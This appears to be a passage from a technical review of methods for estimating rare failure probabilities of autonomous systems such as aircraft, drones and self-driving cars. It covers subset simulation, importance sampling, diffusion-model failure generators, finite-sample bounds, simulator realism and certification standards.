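For the drifting aircraft, the average miss distance starts at 15 m and falls by about 5 m for each unit of κ, approaching zero near κ = 3. The triangle under this line has an area of 22.5, which is the large-deviations estimate of −ln p. The actual average approaches zero gradually instead of stopping there, which adds the 2.8 missing from the estimate.

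After a search of 100,000 runs, Lipkis and Agogino simulated another 10⁷ runs, 1,000 for each of 10,000 penalties. Their estimate of ln p was −25.48, with a standard error of 0.58, and the true value is −25.34. This puts the estimate of p 13% too low, with one standard error being a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. The shifted proposal, which needs 770 runs for a 10% error, would match this precision with about 25 runs, so the chain is a very inefficient way to estimate p on this problem.

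Most of that error is avoidable. Lipkis and Agogino set the penalty using a number θ, chosen at random between 0 and 1. On this problem, the random choice alone produces a standard error of about 0.56, so evenly spaced values of θ should give a much better estimate from the same number of runs.

They also repeated the experiment 1,000 times and found that the estimates of ln p were too high by 0.7 standard errors on average, which would make p about 50% too high. They leave the cause open, but two features of the algorithm bias the estimates upward. Each chain starts at a failing path and includes its first few runs in the average, when the miss distance is still too small. The formula also gives huge weights to values of θ very close to zero, which most samples miss. In theory, these weights make the variance infinite. For safety purposes, overestimating p somewhat is at least better than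 underestimating it.

### What the chain offers in harder problems

The chain is more useful when nobody can write down a good proposal. It has no importance weights, so small errors don't compound over a long run. If it starts from a slightly wrong path, it moves toward more typical failures. It also follows the shape of the failure set, even when the disturbances depend on each other in complicated ways. Lipkis and Agogino add that a tester who slightly changes the disturbance model can rerun the chain without repeating the search.

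A chain can still miss a failure mode. If the aircraft also fails by ending up 15 m too high, a chain of low failures would have to jump 30 m to reach the high ones, which almost never happens. Path sampling can still estimate p correctly in this case. Under a weak penalty, the chain moves freely between sinking and rising paths. Under a strong one, it gets stuck on one side, but the average miss distance is the same on both. The estimated probability therefore doubles, as it should, even though every failure in the sample is a low one. This works only because the two limits are symmetric. With the upper limit at 14 m, the shifted proposal gave an estimate 20 times too low, and a rough calculation suggests that path sampling would still be too low by a factor of three or four.

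In a second test, Lipkis and Agogino planted a bug in the controller of a simulated multirotor, a drone with several rotors. The drone has to hover at the center of a square that extends 1 unit in each direction, while random noise pushes it around. Its controller corrects either x or y at each step, whichever is further off, and does nothing if the drone is close enough to the center. The engineer meant "close enough" to require a small value of |x| + |y|, but a sign error turned the rule into

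| |x| − |y| | < 0.05

This condition holds along both diagonals, out to the corners. A drone that drifts along a diagonal gets no correction, but the noise usually pushes it off the diagonal before it can leave the square.

In 10⁷ Monte Carlo runs, the drone never left the square. The reinforcement learning search needed about 10,000 runs to learn paths to failure, and the chain then produced a large set of failures. An engineer who saw one path to a corner might blame an unlucky series of gusts, but many failures along the same diagonals point to the faulty rule. Lipkis and Agogino note that testing the limits of x and y separately would not necessarily have revealed the fault. They give no failure probability for this problem, so it tests the sampling but not the probability estimate.

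### Eleven easier stages

*Subset simulation* needs no AST path, because it works its way from ordinary runs to failures in stages. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, credits the method to Siu-Kui Au and James Beck, who developed it for structures such as tall buildings and bridges in earthquakes. The tester supplies the disturbance model and a miss distance, and the method proceeds as follows:

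1. Draw n runs from the disturbance model and rank them by miss distance.
2. Set a threshold that only the closest tenth of the runs meet.
3. Start a Markov chain from each of those runs, rejecting any altered run that misses the threshold, until there are n runs again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new runs, tightening the threshold each time, until at least a tenth of the runs are real failures.
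5. Multiply the pass rates of all the stages to get p.

The usual pass rate is 0.1, and *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3. A much lower rate would make passing each stage a rare event, and a much higher one would require too many stages.

The drifting aircraft needs eleven stages, since its failure probability is almost exactly 0.1¹¹. The first threshold is a drop of 2.9 m, the second 5.2 m and the tenth 14.2 m. If the runs within a stage were independent, reducing the error to 10% would take about 9,900 runs per stage, or 99,000 in total. The real number is higher because successive runs in a Markov chain resemble each other. This takes far more computation than the shifted proposal, but roughly as much as finding the path.

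The Markov chain in step 3 is designed for runs with many disturbances. It changes each disturbance separately, accepts or rejects each change using that disturbance's own density, and only then simulates the whole run to check the threshold. Zuev writes that about 1,000 inputs are not unusual in reliability problems. An ordinary chain that changed them all at once would almost always produce a far less likely run and reject it.

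The choice of miss distance matters because it determines which runs are kept at each stage. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) points out that the standard method assumes that the region inside the threshold gradually takes on the shape of the real failure set. If an aircraft can fail by flying too high or too low, but the tester measures only its distance from the lower limit, the first stage discards every run that has gained height, and the high failures never appear. If the tester measures the distance to the nearer limit, both kinds of failure appear in roughly the right proportions.

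The straight-line distance between two aircraft causes a similar problem. It is only a rough measure of how close they came to a near mid-air collision, so an early stage can discard the more dangerous runs. If the simulator outputs only whether a run failed, all the safe runs get the same score and the method cannot set its first threshold.

### Following the slope toward failure

In 2020, Sinha, O’Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the hard thresholds with a penalty that grows from stage to stage, as in path sampling. Their method also uses the *gradient* of the miss distance, which gives the direction in which to change the disturbances to bring the run closer to failure. Each stage has four steps:

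1. Strengthen the penalty by an amount that depends on how close the current runs are to failure.
2. Resample the runs in favor of those closer to failure, then alter them with a Markov chain that uses the gradient.
3. Train a neural network to reshape the cloud of runs into a standard normal distribution.
4. Use the reshaped runs to estimate how much the total penalized likelihood has fallen since the last stage.

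Multiplying these ratios together, with a final correction for runs that are still safe, gives p. The reshaping makes successive stages overlap more, which reduces the error in each ratio. In theory, the computation needed for a given accuracy grows like (ln p)², compared with 1/p for Monte Carlo simulation.

Sinha and colleagues gave all methods the same budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 simulations, and repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error as a percentage of p. Multilevel splitting is a close relative of subset simulation.

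| System | Failure probability | Monte Carlo | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing agent A | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing agent B | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

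The mountain car is a simulated car that has to climb a hill. Other researchers had formally proved that its neural network controller succeeds from a range of starting positions if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed, and the controller then failed about once in 60,000 runs. The failure region has such an irregular shape that multilevel splitting did worse than Monte Carlo simulation.

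The two racing agents had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but agent A was two to three times as likely to do extremely badly and had two distinct failure modes, while agent B had one.

The method's main weakness is that it needs gradients, which many simulators can't supply. The racing game couldn't, so Sinha and colleagues estimated them from a statistical model of the game. The errors were much larger for the game than for the rockets.

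### Choosing where to test next

When each test is slow to run and only a few inputs vary, a tester can instead map which inputs cause failures. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) does this with a *surrogate model*, a fast statistical model that predicts whether an untried input will cause a failure and how uncertain that prediction is. The model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar inputs tend to have similar results. The method only needs to know whether the system failed in each test, so the tester doesn't have to design a miss distance.

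Each round adds three tests. The first is where the surrogate is most uncertain, the second is on the predicted boundary between failure and success, and the third is drawn at random from the predicted failure region. The choice of the first two also favors likely inputs, though less strongly as testing goes on. After the last round, the method estimates p by evaluating the surrogate on a grid of 500 × 500 points and weighting each point by its likelihood.

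With 999 tests, the method had errors of 0.1% to 0.7% on three artificial problems with known answers. The same surrogate had errors of 5% to 26% when the tests were spread uniformly at random. Exploration was essential on a problem with two separate failure regions and only 90 tests, where testing only the predicted boundary gave an error of 94%, compared with 4% for all three kinds of test together.

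Moss and colleagues then tested a neural network that finds the runway in camera images, part of an automatic landing system for a cargo aircraft. They varied the distance to the runway and the angle of approach, and counted an image as a failure if the network missed the runway. Of 999 simulated images, 571 were failures, and the estimate of p settled at 5.8 × 10⁻³ after a little over 400 images. At that probability, Monte Carlo simulation would have found about six failures in 999 images. The true probability is unknown, so the test shows that the estimate is stable but not whether it is accurate.

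With five inputs instead of two, the same grid would have 3 × 10¹³ points. Moss and colleagues suggest other sampling methods for such cases, but a long run with a new disturbance at every step would still have far too many inputs to map this way.

### Proposals that react to the current state

In 2024, Delecki and colleagues returned to importance sampling with a proposal distribution that depends on the simulator's current state. A neural network takes that state and outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, and the method draws the next disturbance from it. The network therefore only has to learn a distribution over the next disturbance, rather than over whole runs.

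The network starts by matching the disturbance model. In each iteration, the method draws a batch of runs from the current proposal and uses some of them to replace runs in a stored set, favoring those that are likely and close to failure. It then trains the network to make the stored runs more probable. The method uses a smooth score near the failure boundary instead of a yes-or-no test, which would reject almost every early run. The final estimate of p uses all the runs and their weights.

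The table shows the average error over ten trials of 50,000 runs each. The cross-entropy method, an older technique, repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the most dangerous runs.

| System | Steps | Failure probability | Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing pendulum | 20 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 100 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 9% |
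| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 200 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 9% |

Monte Carlo simulation would need roughly 20 to 200 times as many runs to match the last column. The reference value may limit the pendulum result, because it comes from about 196 failures in 10⁷ runs and so has an error of about 7%.

The pendulum can fall to either side, just as the aircraft can fail above or below. The cross-entropy method found failures on only one side, and its estimates were about half the true value. The state-dependent proposal covers both sides because it pushes the pendulum further in whichever direction it is already leaning. For the F-16, the proposal learned to falsify the roll angle just before the controller pulls up, which delays the maneuver.

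The method needs to read the state, set the disturbances and measure how close a run is to failure. It also draws the starting state from its ordinary distribution, which is a problem when failures tend to come from unusual starts, as in the landing problem. The aircraft encounters start at random, which may be one reason the error was largest there. All four failures are also fairly common by certification standards. Three occur at least once in 50,000 runs and the fourth almost that often, so the results don't show how the method performs when the failure probability is 10⁻⁹.

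### Generating failures with diffusion models

A *diffusion model* is a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps. Its best-known use is generating images. In their study of a simulated car at an intersection, Wang and colleagues used one to generate sequences of sensor errors that lead to a collision.

The model generates a batch of error sequences, the simulator measures how close each one brings the two cars, and the model trains on the tenth that bring them closest. In the next round, the tester asks the model for sequences that bring the cars even closer. This resembles subset simulation, except that a neural network, rather than a Markov chain, produces the new runs.

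Wang and colleagues compared the generated collisions with the reference sample. *Coverage* is the share of real failures with a generated failure nearby.

| Direction of the other car | Failure rate, Monte Carlo | Failure rate, diffusion model | Coverage, diffusion model | Coverage, cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145% | 21% | 80% | no failures found |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.9% | 43% | 24% |
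| East | 0.0093% | 1.6% | 78% | 38% |
| North | 0.076% | 0.5% | 90% | 48% |

Training took 16 to 90 hours on one graphics card. The model increased the failure rate most for the rarest collisions, by a factor of about 150,000, and least for collisions from the north, by a factor of about six. It missed more than half of the variety in collisions from the west.

These samples don't provide a failure probability, because reweighting them would require the density of each sample under the diffusion model, which is hard to calculate. After the first round, training doesn't use the disturbance model either, so nothing corrects the proportions if the network starts to produce too many failures of one kind. A varied set of generated failures can still be useful. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) trains smaller, faster copies of such models so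 that a simulated car can generate possible failures and account for them as it drives. This car had fewer collisions and delays than one using the Intelligent Driver Model.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) compares AST with a diffusion model on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the test scenario, a second vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the disturbances are errors in that vehicle's perceived position.

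| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log density of the collisions | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 2,000 | none | not applicable | not applicable |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

After both methods had 1,000 training runs, AST caused collisions almost every time, but they all followed a similar pattern. The diffusion model's collisions were rarer and more varied.

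More surprisingly, they were also far more likely. AST is meant to find the most likely failure, so the lower density of its failures means that its search had not finished. Runs of different lengths are not strictly comparable, but the gap is very large. In trials with other settings, the average log density ranged from about −1,200 to −7,500. A high failure rate therefore doesn't show that AST has found the most likely path, and a second method can reveal when it hasn't.

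The diffusion model's nine collisions also helped with diagnosis. In four of them, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

### A bound that holds for a finite number of runs

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, provide a guarantee that p is below a certain value after a given number of runs, which none of these estimates does. They ask how often a controller fails when the starting conditions come from a set that a simplified model had marked as safe.

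They first explore that set to learn where failures occur. The proposal then draws from the suspected failure region with probability α and from the ordinary distribution otherwise, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). After N independent runs, the following bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

p ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/δ)/N) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(N − 1))

Z is the importance sampling estimate, and V is the sample variance of the weighted results. The second term accounts for ordinary random error. The third accounts for rare, heavily weighted failures that may be missing from the sample and so not reflected in V.

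In a test with a simulated quadrotor, p was about 0.0137. With a million runs and a one-in-a-million chance of error, the bound was 0.0138, while the standard bound from Monte Carlo runs was 0.0143. The learned failure region missed some failures, which could loosen the bound but not invalidate it.

The improvement disappears for very rare failures, because the third term shrinks only like 1/N. Even if no run fails, a 95% bound is about 8.6W/N, while the rule of three gives 3/N for ordinary Monte Carlo runs. To show that the drifting aircraft's failure probability is below even 2 × 10⁻¹¹, the certificate would need at least 430 billion runs, while ordinary Monte Carlo would need 150 billion without a failure. The certificate needs so many because its bound has to allow for failures outside the suspected region, and only the runs from the ordinary distribution can find those.

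Arief and colleagues avoid this by assuming that more extreme disturbances never undo a failure. Dietrich and colleagues don't need that assumption, but they need to calculate both densities exactly, and the ordinary distribution has to stay within the set under test. The runs must also be independent draws from a proposal fixed beforehand. The guarantee no longer holds if the tester adjusts the proposal during the final runs or stops as soon as the bound looks good.

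### Choosing a method by its purpose

The best method depends on what the tester wants to do with the result:

| Purpose | What the tester needs | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Find a bug during development | One likely failure, quickly | AST |
| Understand a weakness or check a repair | Varied failures in realistic proportions | A Markov chain from several AST paths, or a diffusion model |
| Compare two designs | A failure probability for each | Subset simulation, bridge sampling or a state-dependent proposal |
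| Decide whether a system is safe enough | An upper limit on the probability | A finite-sample bound or Monte Carlo runs |

A single path is enough to start debugging, but it is a poor test of the repair. A repair that prevents failure under one sequence of gusts may leave thousands of similar sequences that still cause one. The tester should sample new failures after the repair, because rerunning the old ones only shows that the system now survives the cases the engineer has already seen.

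Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the failure probability p. Moss and colleagues argue that a method for estimating p also does the other two, because it finds failures along the way and the tester can pick out the most likely one. This is convincing when a surrogate maps the whole failure set, as it can with two inputs. For long runs, a method that does one task well may not do the others. Path sampling can give the right probability for the aircraft with two limits while producing only low failures, and a diffusion model can produce a wide variety of failures without estimating their probability.

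The choice also depends on the number of inputs and the available measurements. With a few inputs and slow tests, few methods do better than a surrogate. With hundreds of disturbances and a good miss distance, subset simulation is sensible to try first because it needs neither gradients nor training. If the miss distance is poor, AST with a search method such as Go-Explore may be the only practical way to find a first failure, and a Markov chain can then explore the failures around it.

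## How the results depend on the disturbance model and the simulator

The failure probability of the drifting aircraft is exact only if the gusts follow the assumed distribution. For a real system, the disturbance model and the simulator are both approximations. A small error in either can change the failure probability p by a factor of hundreds, even when the most likely failure path stays the same.

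### Small errors in the gusts

For the drifting aircraft, p depends only on β, which is 15 m divided by the standard deviation of the total drop:

p = 1 − Φ(β) ≈ exp(−β²/2) / (β√(2π))

In the original model, β² = 225/5 = 45.

Suppose the true standard deviation of a gust is 1.1 m, 10% more than the tester assumed. The variance of the total is 5 × 1.21 = 6.05, and β² falls to 37.2. The exponent −β²/2 rises by 3.9, which multiplies p by about 50, and the smaller β in the denominator adds another 10%. The exact result is 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 54 times the original value. An equal error in the other direction would change p by a larger factor. With a standard deviation of 0.9 m, p would be about 1/220 of its original value.

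Now suppose that the standard deviation is 1 m after all, but every pair of gusts has a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because downdrafts tend to last longer than a second. The variance of the sum of the gusts is then 7, the total of five variances of 1 and 20 covariances of 0.1 (each of the ten pairs counts twice). This gives β² = 32.1 and p = 7.2 × 10⁻⁹, about 730 times the original value.

The effects are this large because the failure is so rare. If the aircraft failed once in a thousand runs, the same 10% error in the standard deviation would multiply p by only 2.5.

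Neither change affects the most likely path, which still loses 3 m at every step. In both models the five gusts are interchangeable, so reordering the drops on a failing path changes neither its density nor the total drop. Any uneven path is therefore as likely as its reorderings, and the average of them all is the even path with the same total. Because the logarithm of a normal density curves downward in every direction, that even path is more likely than any of the uneven ones. The most likely path depends only on how likely failures are relative to one another, whereas p depends on how likely they are relative to ordinary runs.

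A tester who has used importance sampling can check small changes like these without running the simulator again, by recomputing the weight of each saved run with the new disturbance model's density. For both changes above, the 770 runs from the earlier calculation would still give p to within about 10%.

### When the most likely path changes

The argument for the even path assumes interchangeable gusts and a density whose logarithm is concave. One of these assumptions fails in each of the last two rows of this table.

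| Disturbance model | Failure probability | Compared with the original | Most likely path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.85 × 10⁻¹² | 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Standard deviation of 1.1 m | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 54 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Correlation of 0.1 between all steps | 7.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 730 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Correlation of 0.1 between neighboring steps only | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 24 | 2.8, 3.1, 3.1, 3.1, 2.8 |
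| One gust in a million comes from a storm | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 36,000 | 14.4 in one step, 0.1 in the others |

If only neighboring gusts are correlated, the middle three have two neighbors each and the outer two have one. For normally distributed gusts, each drop on the most likely path is proportional to that gust's covariance with the total, which is 1.2 for the middle gusts and 1.1 for the outer ones. The path therefore changes slightly.

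In the last row, each gust has a one-in-a-million chance of coming from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 m instead of 1 m. The path with a single huge drop is now about 200 times as likely as the even path. Reweighting the old runs would not reveal this, because none of them contains a drop of that size.

A distribution whose log-density falls linearly on each side of zero lies between these extremes. With such gusts, every way of dividing 15 m among the five downdrafts is equally likely, so there is no single most likely path. If the tail falls more slowly, one large gust is the more likely explanation. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, study the same kind of problem, in which a sum of independent terms exceeds a high level. They describe the light-tailed case as many small shifts and the heavy-tailed case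 as one "big jump".

### Where disturbance models come from

Aviation has some of the best data. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that the encounter models used to test ACAS X come from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Researchers picked out the encounters between aircraft and fitted two linked statistical models to them, one that generates the starting situation and one that generates each second from the one before. The models include dependencies, such as that aircraft tend to fly faster at higher altitudes. *Correlated* models also account for air traffic control, which often makes the movements of two aircraft depend on each other. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) states that sets of encounters drawn from such models are generally accepted as standards for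 measuring collision avoidance systems.

There may be too little data to fit a model for new types of aircraft. Katz and colleagues write that designers then have to rely on expert knowledge.

Road models often come from recordings of human drivers. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models a car that moves between eight states, depending on whether it is at an intersection, driving fast, or braking for a hazard. The researchers estimated the rate of each move by counting how often it occurred in a data set. Cars went from driving fast to braking 2,870 times on open road but only twice at an intersection. Those two observations gave an estimated rate of 1,800 per hour, with a 95% confidence interval from about 220 to 5,000. This uncertainty matters because braking at speed in an intersection is one of the two states in which the model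 allows a serious accident.

Testers have the least data on the rare disturbances that cause rare failures. If a tester knows that the aircraft's gusts are normally distributed, about 2,200 recorded gusts are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within 1.5%, and therefore p to within a factor of two. But only about three of those gusts will be downdrafts of more than 3 m, so the tester has very little evidence about whether the normal distribution still holds at that strength. Even with 100,000 recorded gusts, there would be a 90% chance that none came from the storm in the table.

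Drawing directly from the recorded gusts does not avoid the problem. A set of 500 recorded gusts has about an even chance of containing no downdraft of 3 m or more. If it contains none, no five gusts can add up to 15 m, and the estimated failure probability is exactly zero.

Huang and colleagues calculate how far into the tail the data must reach. The required range grows only with the logarithm of the number of terms when the tails are light, as in a normal distribution, but faster than the number of terms when they are heavy. In the heavy-tailed case, a model that stops too early misses almost all of the failure probability. The researchers also tried the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. It vastly understated the uncertainty for heavy-tailed problems, even with close to 1/p observations. Extrapolating the tail with extreme value theory helped somewhat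 but could introduce its own bias. The theory was more reliable for detecting heavy tails and thus the need for more data.

A model built from plenty of data can still be wrong because it leaves something out. In the ACAS X tests, the simulated pilots did not react to traffic alerts, so Lee and colleagues thought that sudden maneuvers were rarer in reality than their model predicted. The search therefore ranked failures involving these maneuvers too high, and a failure probability based on the same model would also have been too high. A probability alone would not have revealed the error, but it was easy to see in the path, because anyone who knows how pilots fly can judge whether a maneuver is plausible.

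### Errors in the simulator

A simulator can report failures that would not happen in reality and miss failures that would. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies of simulated driving tests, calls the first kind of error a false alarm and the second false confidence.

The most likely failure path is particularly prone to false alarms because it often only just fails. Suppose the simulator exaggerates the effect of every gust on the aircraft by 10%. The search will then return five gusts that each lower the real aircraft by 2.73 m, for a total of 13.6 m, which is not a failure. The estimate of p will be 54 times too high. If the simulator instead understates the effect by 10%, the search will return gusts that lower the real aircraft by a total of 16.7 m, which is a real failure, but the estimate of p will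 be about 220 times too low. A tester who confirms this path on the real aircraft may therefore trust the simulator even though it makes the aircraft look far too safe.

A search can also exploit simulator errors. If a bug makes a fairly likely maneuver cause a crash that would not happen in reality, the search is rewarded for finding that crash. Random runs would trigger the bug only as often as the disturbance model produces the maneuver.

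No search can find a failure whose cause is missing from the simulator. Lee and colleagues simulated noise-free sensors, so their tests of ACAS X could not reveal a failure that depended on sensor noise. Flight tests can fill some of these gaps. Katz and colleagues report that the ACAS X developers flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct their simulation tools. A later nine-month trial in ordinary airspace showed that the traffic alerts and the tracking software still needed changes.

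Using several simulators can help, but they may share the same mistakes. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that agreement between simulators does not imply agreement with reality. Of the 235 studies in their survey, only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight reported whether tests passed or how often the automated system disengaged. Many of the others compared images or sensor readings. A more realistic image may not change how a car behaves, but a small timing error can determine whether the car brakes in time.

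### The same tests in simulation and reality

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) tested two driving systems on a small car on indoor tracks with obstacles, and on a simulated copy of the car on the same tracks. One system was a neural network that steered directly from camera images, and the other located obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a route. The study also used *mixed reality*, in which the real car drove on the real track while the computer inserted virtual objects into its sensor data. Leaving the lane or hitting an obstacle counted as a failure.

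| Track | Driving system | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality | Failures in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar room, hard obstacles | Camera network | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Familiar room, hard obstacles | Depth sensor and planner | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room | Camera network | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New room | Depth sensor and planner | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

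The simulator produced both kinds of error. For the camera network, it was wrong in opposite directions in the two rooms, so a tester couldn't correct its results by adding a safety margin. The numbers are small, and only the difference between five failures and none is, on its own, clearly more than luck.

To find out why the second system failed only in reality, the researchers gave its planner the exact positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, so the failures came from perception. The simulated car also traveled about 30% farther than the real one with the same throttle commands, and it turned left much more tightly. Even so, the two cars followed similar routes once the planner knew where the obstacles were, presumably because the controller kept correcting their course. The size of a simulator error is thus a poor predictor of whether it will change a test's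 outcome.

### When a search finds nothing

The rule of three applies only to runs drawn at random from the disturbance model. AST does not choose its runs this way, so AST runs without a failure give no bound on the failure probability p, however many there are.

For example, suppose engineers have repaired the aircraft so that it withstands any gust, but a software fault makes it crash whenever the gusts add up to within 5 cm of zero. This happens in 1.8% of runs. A search focused on strong downdrafts could run for years without finding the fault, while 300 Monte Carlo runs would miss it less than 1% of the time.

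As in the example, real driving software sometimes fails easier tests after passing harder ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) calls a system *rational* if passing a difficult test implies passing less difficult ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested eight open autopilots for this property and for a related one, which requires a car that completes a maneuver to be able to complete it from every intermediate state. Most did not satisfy these properties. This also casts doubt on methods that assume more extreme disturbances never turn a failure into a pass, as Arief and colleagues did to obtain their upper bound on p.

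A clean search is still some evidence that a fault is absent if the tester knows how often the search finds faults that are present. The tester can estimate this by planting faults in the system and counting how many the search finds. Suppose it finds 90% of them, and before testing the tester thought a fault of this kind was equally likely to be present or absent. After a clean search, the chance that one is present falls from 50% to about 9%. The calculation applies only to faults like the planted ones, and it gives the probability that a fault exists, not how often it would cause a failure.

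To bound p, the tester can add a separate batch of Monte Carlo runs, or build a fixed proposal distribution from what the search has learned and use a finite-sample certificate. Both bounds apply to the simulated system.

### What a proof covers

A formal proof that no failure exists holds only for a mathematical model under stated assumptions. With normally distributed gusts, formal verification could only show that the aircraft can fail, since a normal distribution allows a drop of any size. If the tester assumes that no gust lowers the aircraft by more than 2.9 m, the proof is simple, because five gusts then lower it by at most 14.5 m, which is too little to cause a failure. But a real gust that lowered the aircraft by 3.5 m would break the assumption, and the proof would no longer apply. The proof, like the estimate of p, depends on what the tester believes about rare gusts.

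For complex systems, the calculation is also an obstacle. Katz and colleagues describe a success on a limited problem, a neural network that compresses the tables ACAS X uses to choose its advice. Verification tools can check, for example, that the network always tells a pilot to climb when both aircraft are flying level and the other one is below. Checking this property of one component doesn't establish that the whole system of sensors, pilots and aircraft will avoid every collision. He, Fan and colleagues write in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) that no one has yet been able to prove that an automated car will never crash in real traffic.

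Verification and stress testing can be used together, with proofs covering small components over a whole range of inputs and stress testing used to search for failures that arise when the components interact.

### What safety standards accept

For road vehicles, the most relevant standard is ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a sensor registers a shadow as an obstacle. Manufacturers must set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and choose tests that can show they meet it. They must consider known hazardous scenarios and the risk from unknown ones.

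*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard's example of an automatic emergency brake that sometimes brakes for no reason. The criterion is that this should happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Dividing the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of these collisions gives the average distance between them. By the rule of three, a test fleet would have to drive about three times that distance without any unintended braking to show with 95% confidence that the brake meets the criterion.

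AST fits most naturally into the search for hazardous scenarios, because each failure it finds moves a scenario from the unknown group to the known one. For the scenarios that remain unknown, the standard recommends exploring real traffic and testing fleets over long periods. Manufacturers may use other methods if they can justify them, so the standard does not rule out using a failure probability estimated in simulation. But Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce road testing and concluded that none could fully replace road tests.

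UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument that a product is acceptably safe, with supporting evidence. The standard does not prescribe a test method or a maximum failure probability. A developer can include stress tests, but must argue that the simulator and the disturbance model are good enough to support the claim.

Aviation has gone further in accepting simulated probabilities. Its standard measure for collision avoidance is the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. During development, the ACAS X team regularly presented simulated safety results to the American and European standards committees, and other groups often evaluate such systems independently. After the committees agree on a standard, manufacturers still need aviation authorities to approve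 their equipment and its installation. Katz and colleagues describe stress testing as a way to find weaknesses and guide improvements, and note that neither stress testing nor a probability estimate guarantees performance.

The ratio of two failure probabilities is less sensitive to the disturbance model than the probabilities themselves. Suppose a second aircraft can lose 16 m before it fails. It is about 24 times less likely to fail than the first with gusts of 1 m, and about 14 times less likely with gusts of 1.1 m. The larger gusts raise the first aircraft's failure probability by a factor of 54 and the second's by a factor of 93, but the ratio changes by a factor of only 1.7. The ratio can still be misleading if the model leaves out a kind of encounter that affects the two systems differently.

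### For and against a number in certification

He and colleagues argue that developers should aim to prove that the failure probability is below a stated threshold, because proving that a complex system never fails is impractical. They cite thresholds of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. A threshold gives regulators a clear criterion and lets developers lower the risk in stages. They think simulation alone isn't enough because it can severely underestimate the risk.

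Numerical estimates also help during design. Popov and colleagues modeled how much failures in perception and in decision-making each contribute to accidents, so engineers can work out how reliable each part needs to be. Matching the average human driver in Germany would mean fewer than 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour. Like Kalra and Paddock, Popov and colleagues conclude that test driving before mass deployment cannot demonstrate such rates by itself.

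The main objection is that a very small estimated probability looks more precise than it is. More simulation reduces the sampling error but not the errors in the model, and for rare failures the model errors can be much larger. Li and colleagues go further and conclude that it is currently impossible to guarantee essential properties of autopilots strongly enough. They recommend designing autopilots to behave more consistently, so that the result of each test is a better guide to the results of others.

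The assurance company DNV takes a middle position in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, which presents the certificate of Dietrich and colleagues as DNV's own research. DNV regards "we found no failures in this sample" as weak evidence. It prefers an upper bound on p with stated assumptions, including a realistic simulator and the right distribution of operating conditions, so that others can examine and challenge them. DNV is arguing for a method its own people helped develop, and its position is not a regulatory requirement.

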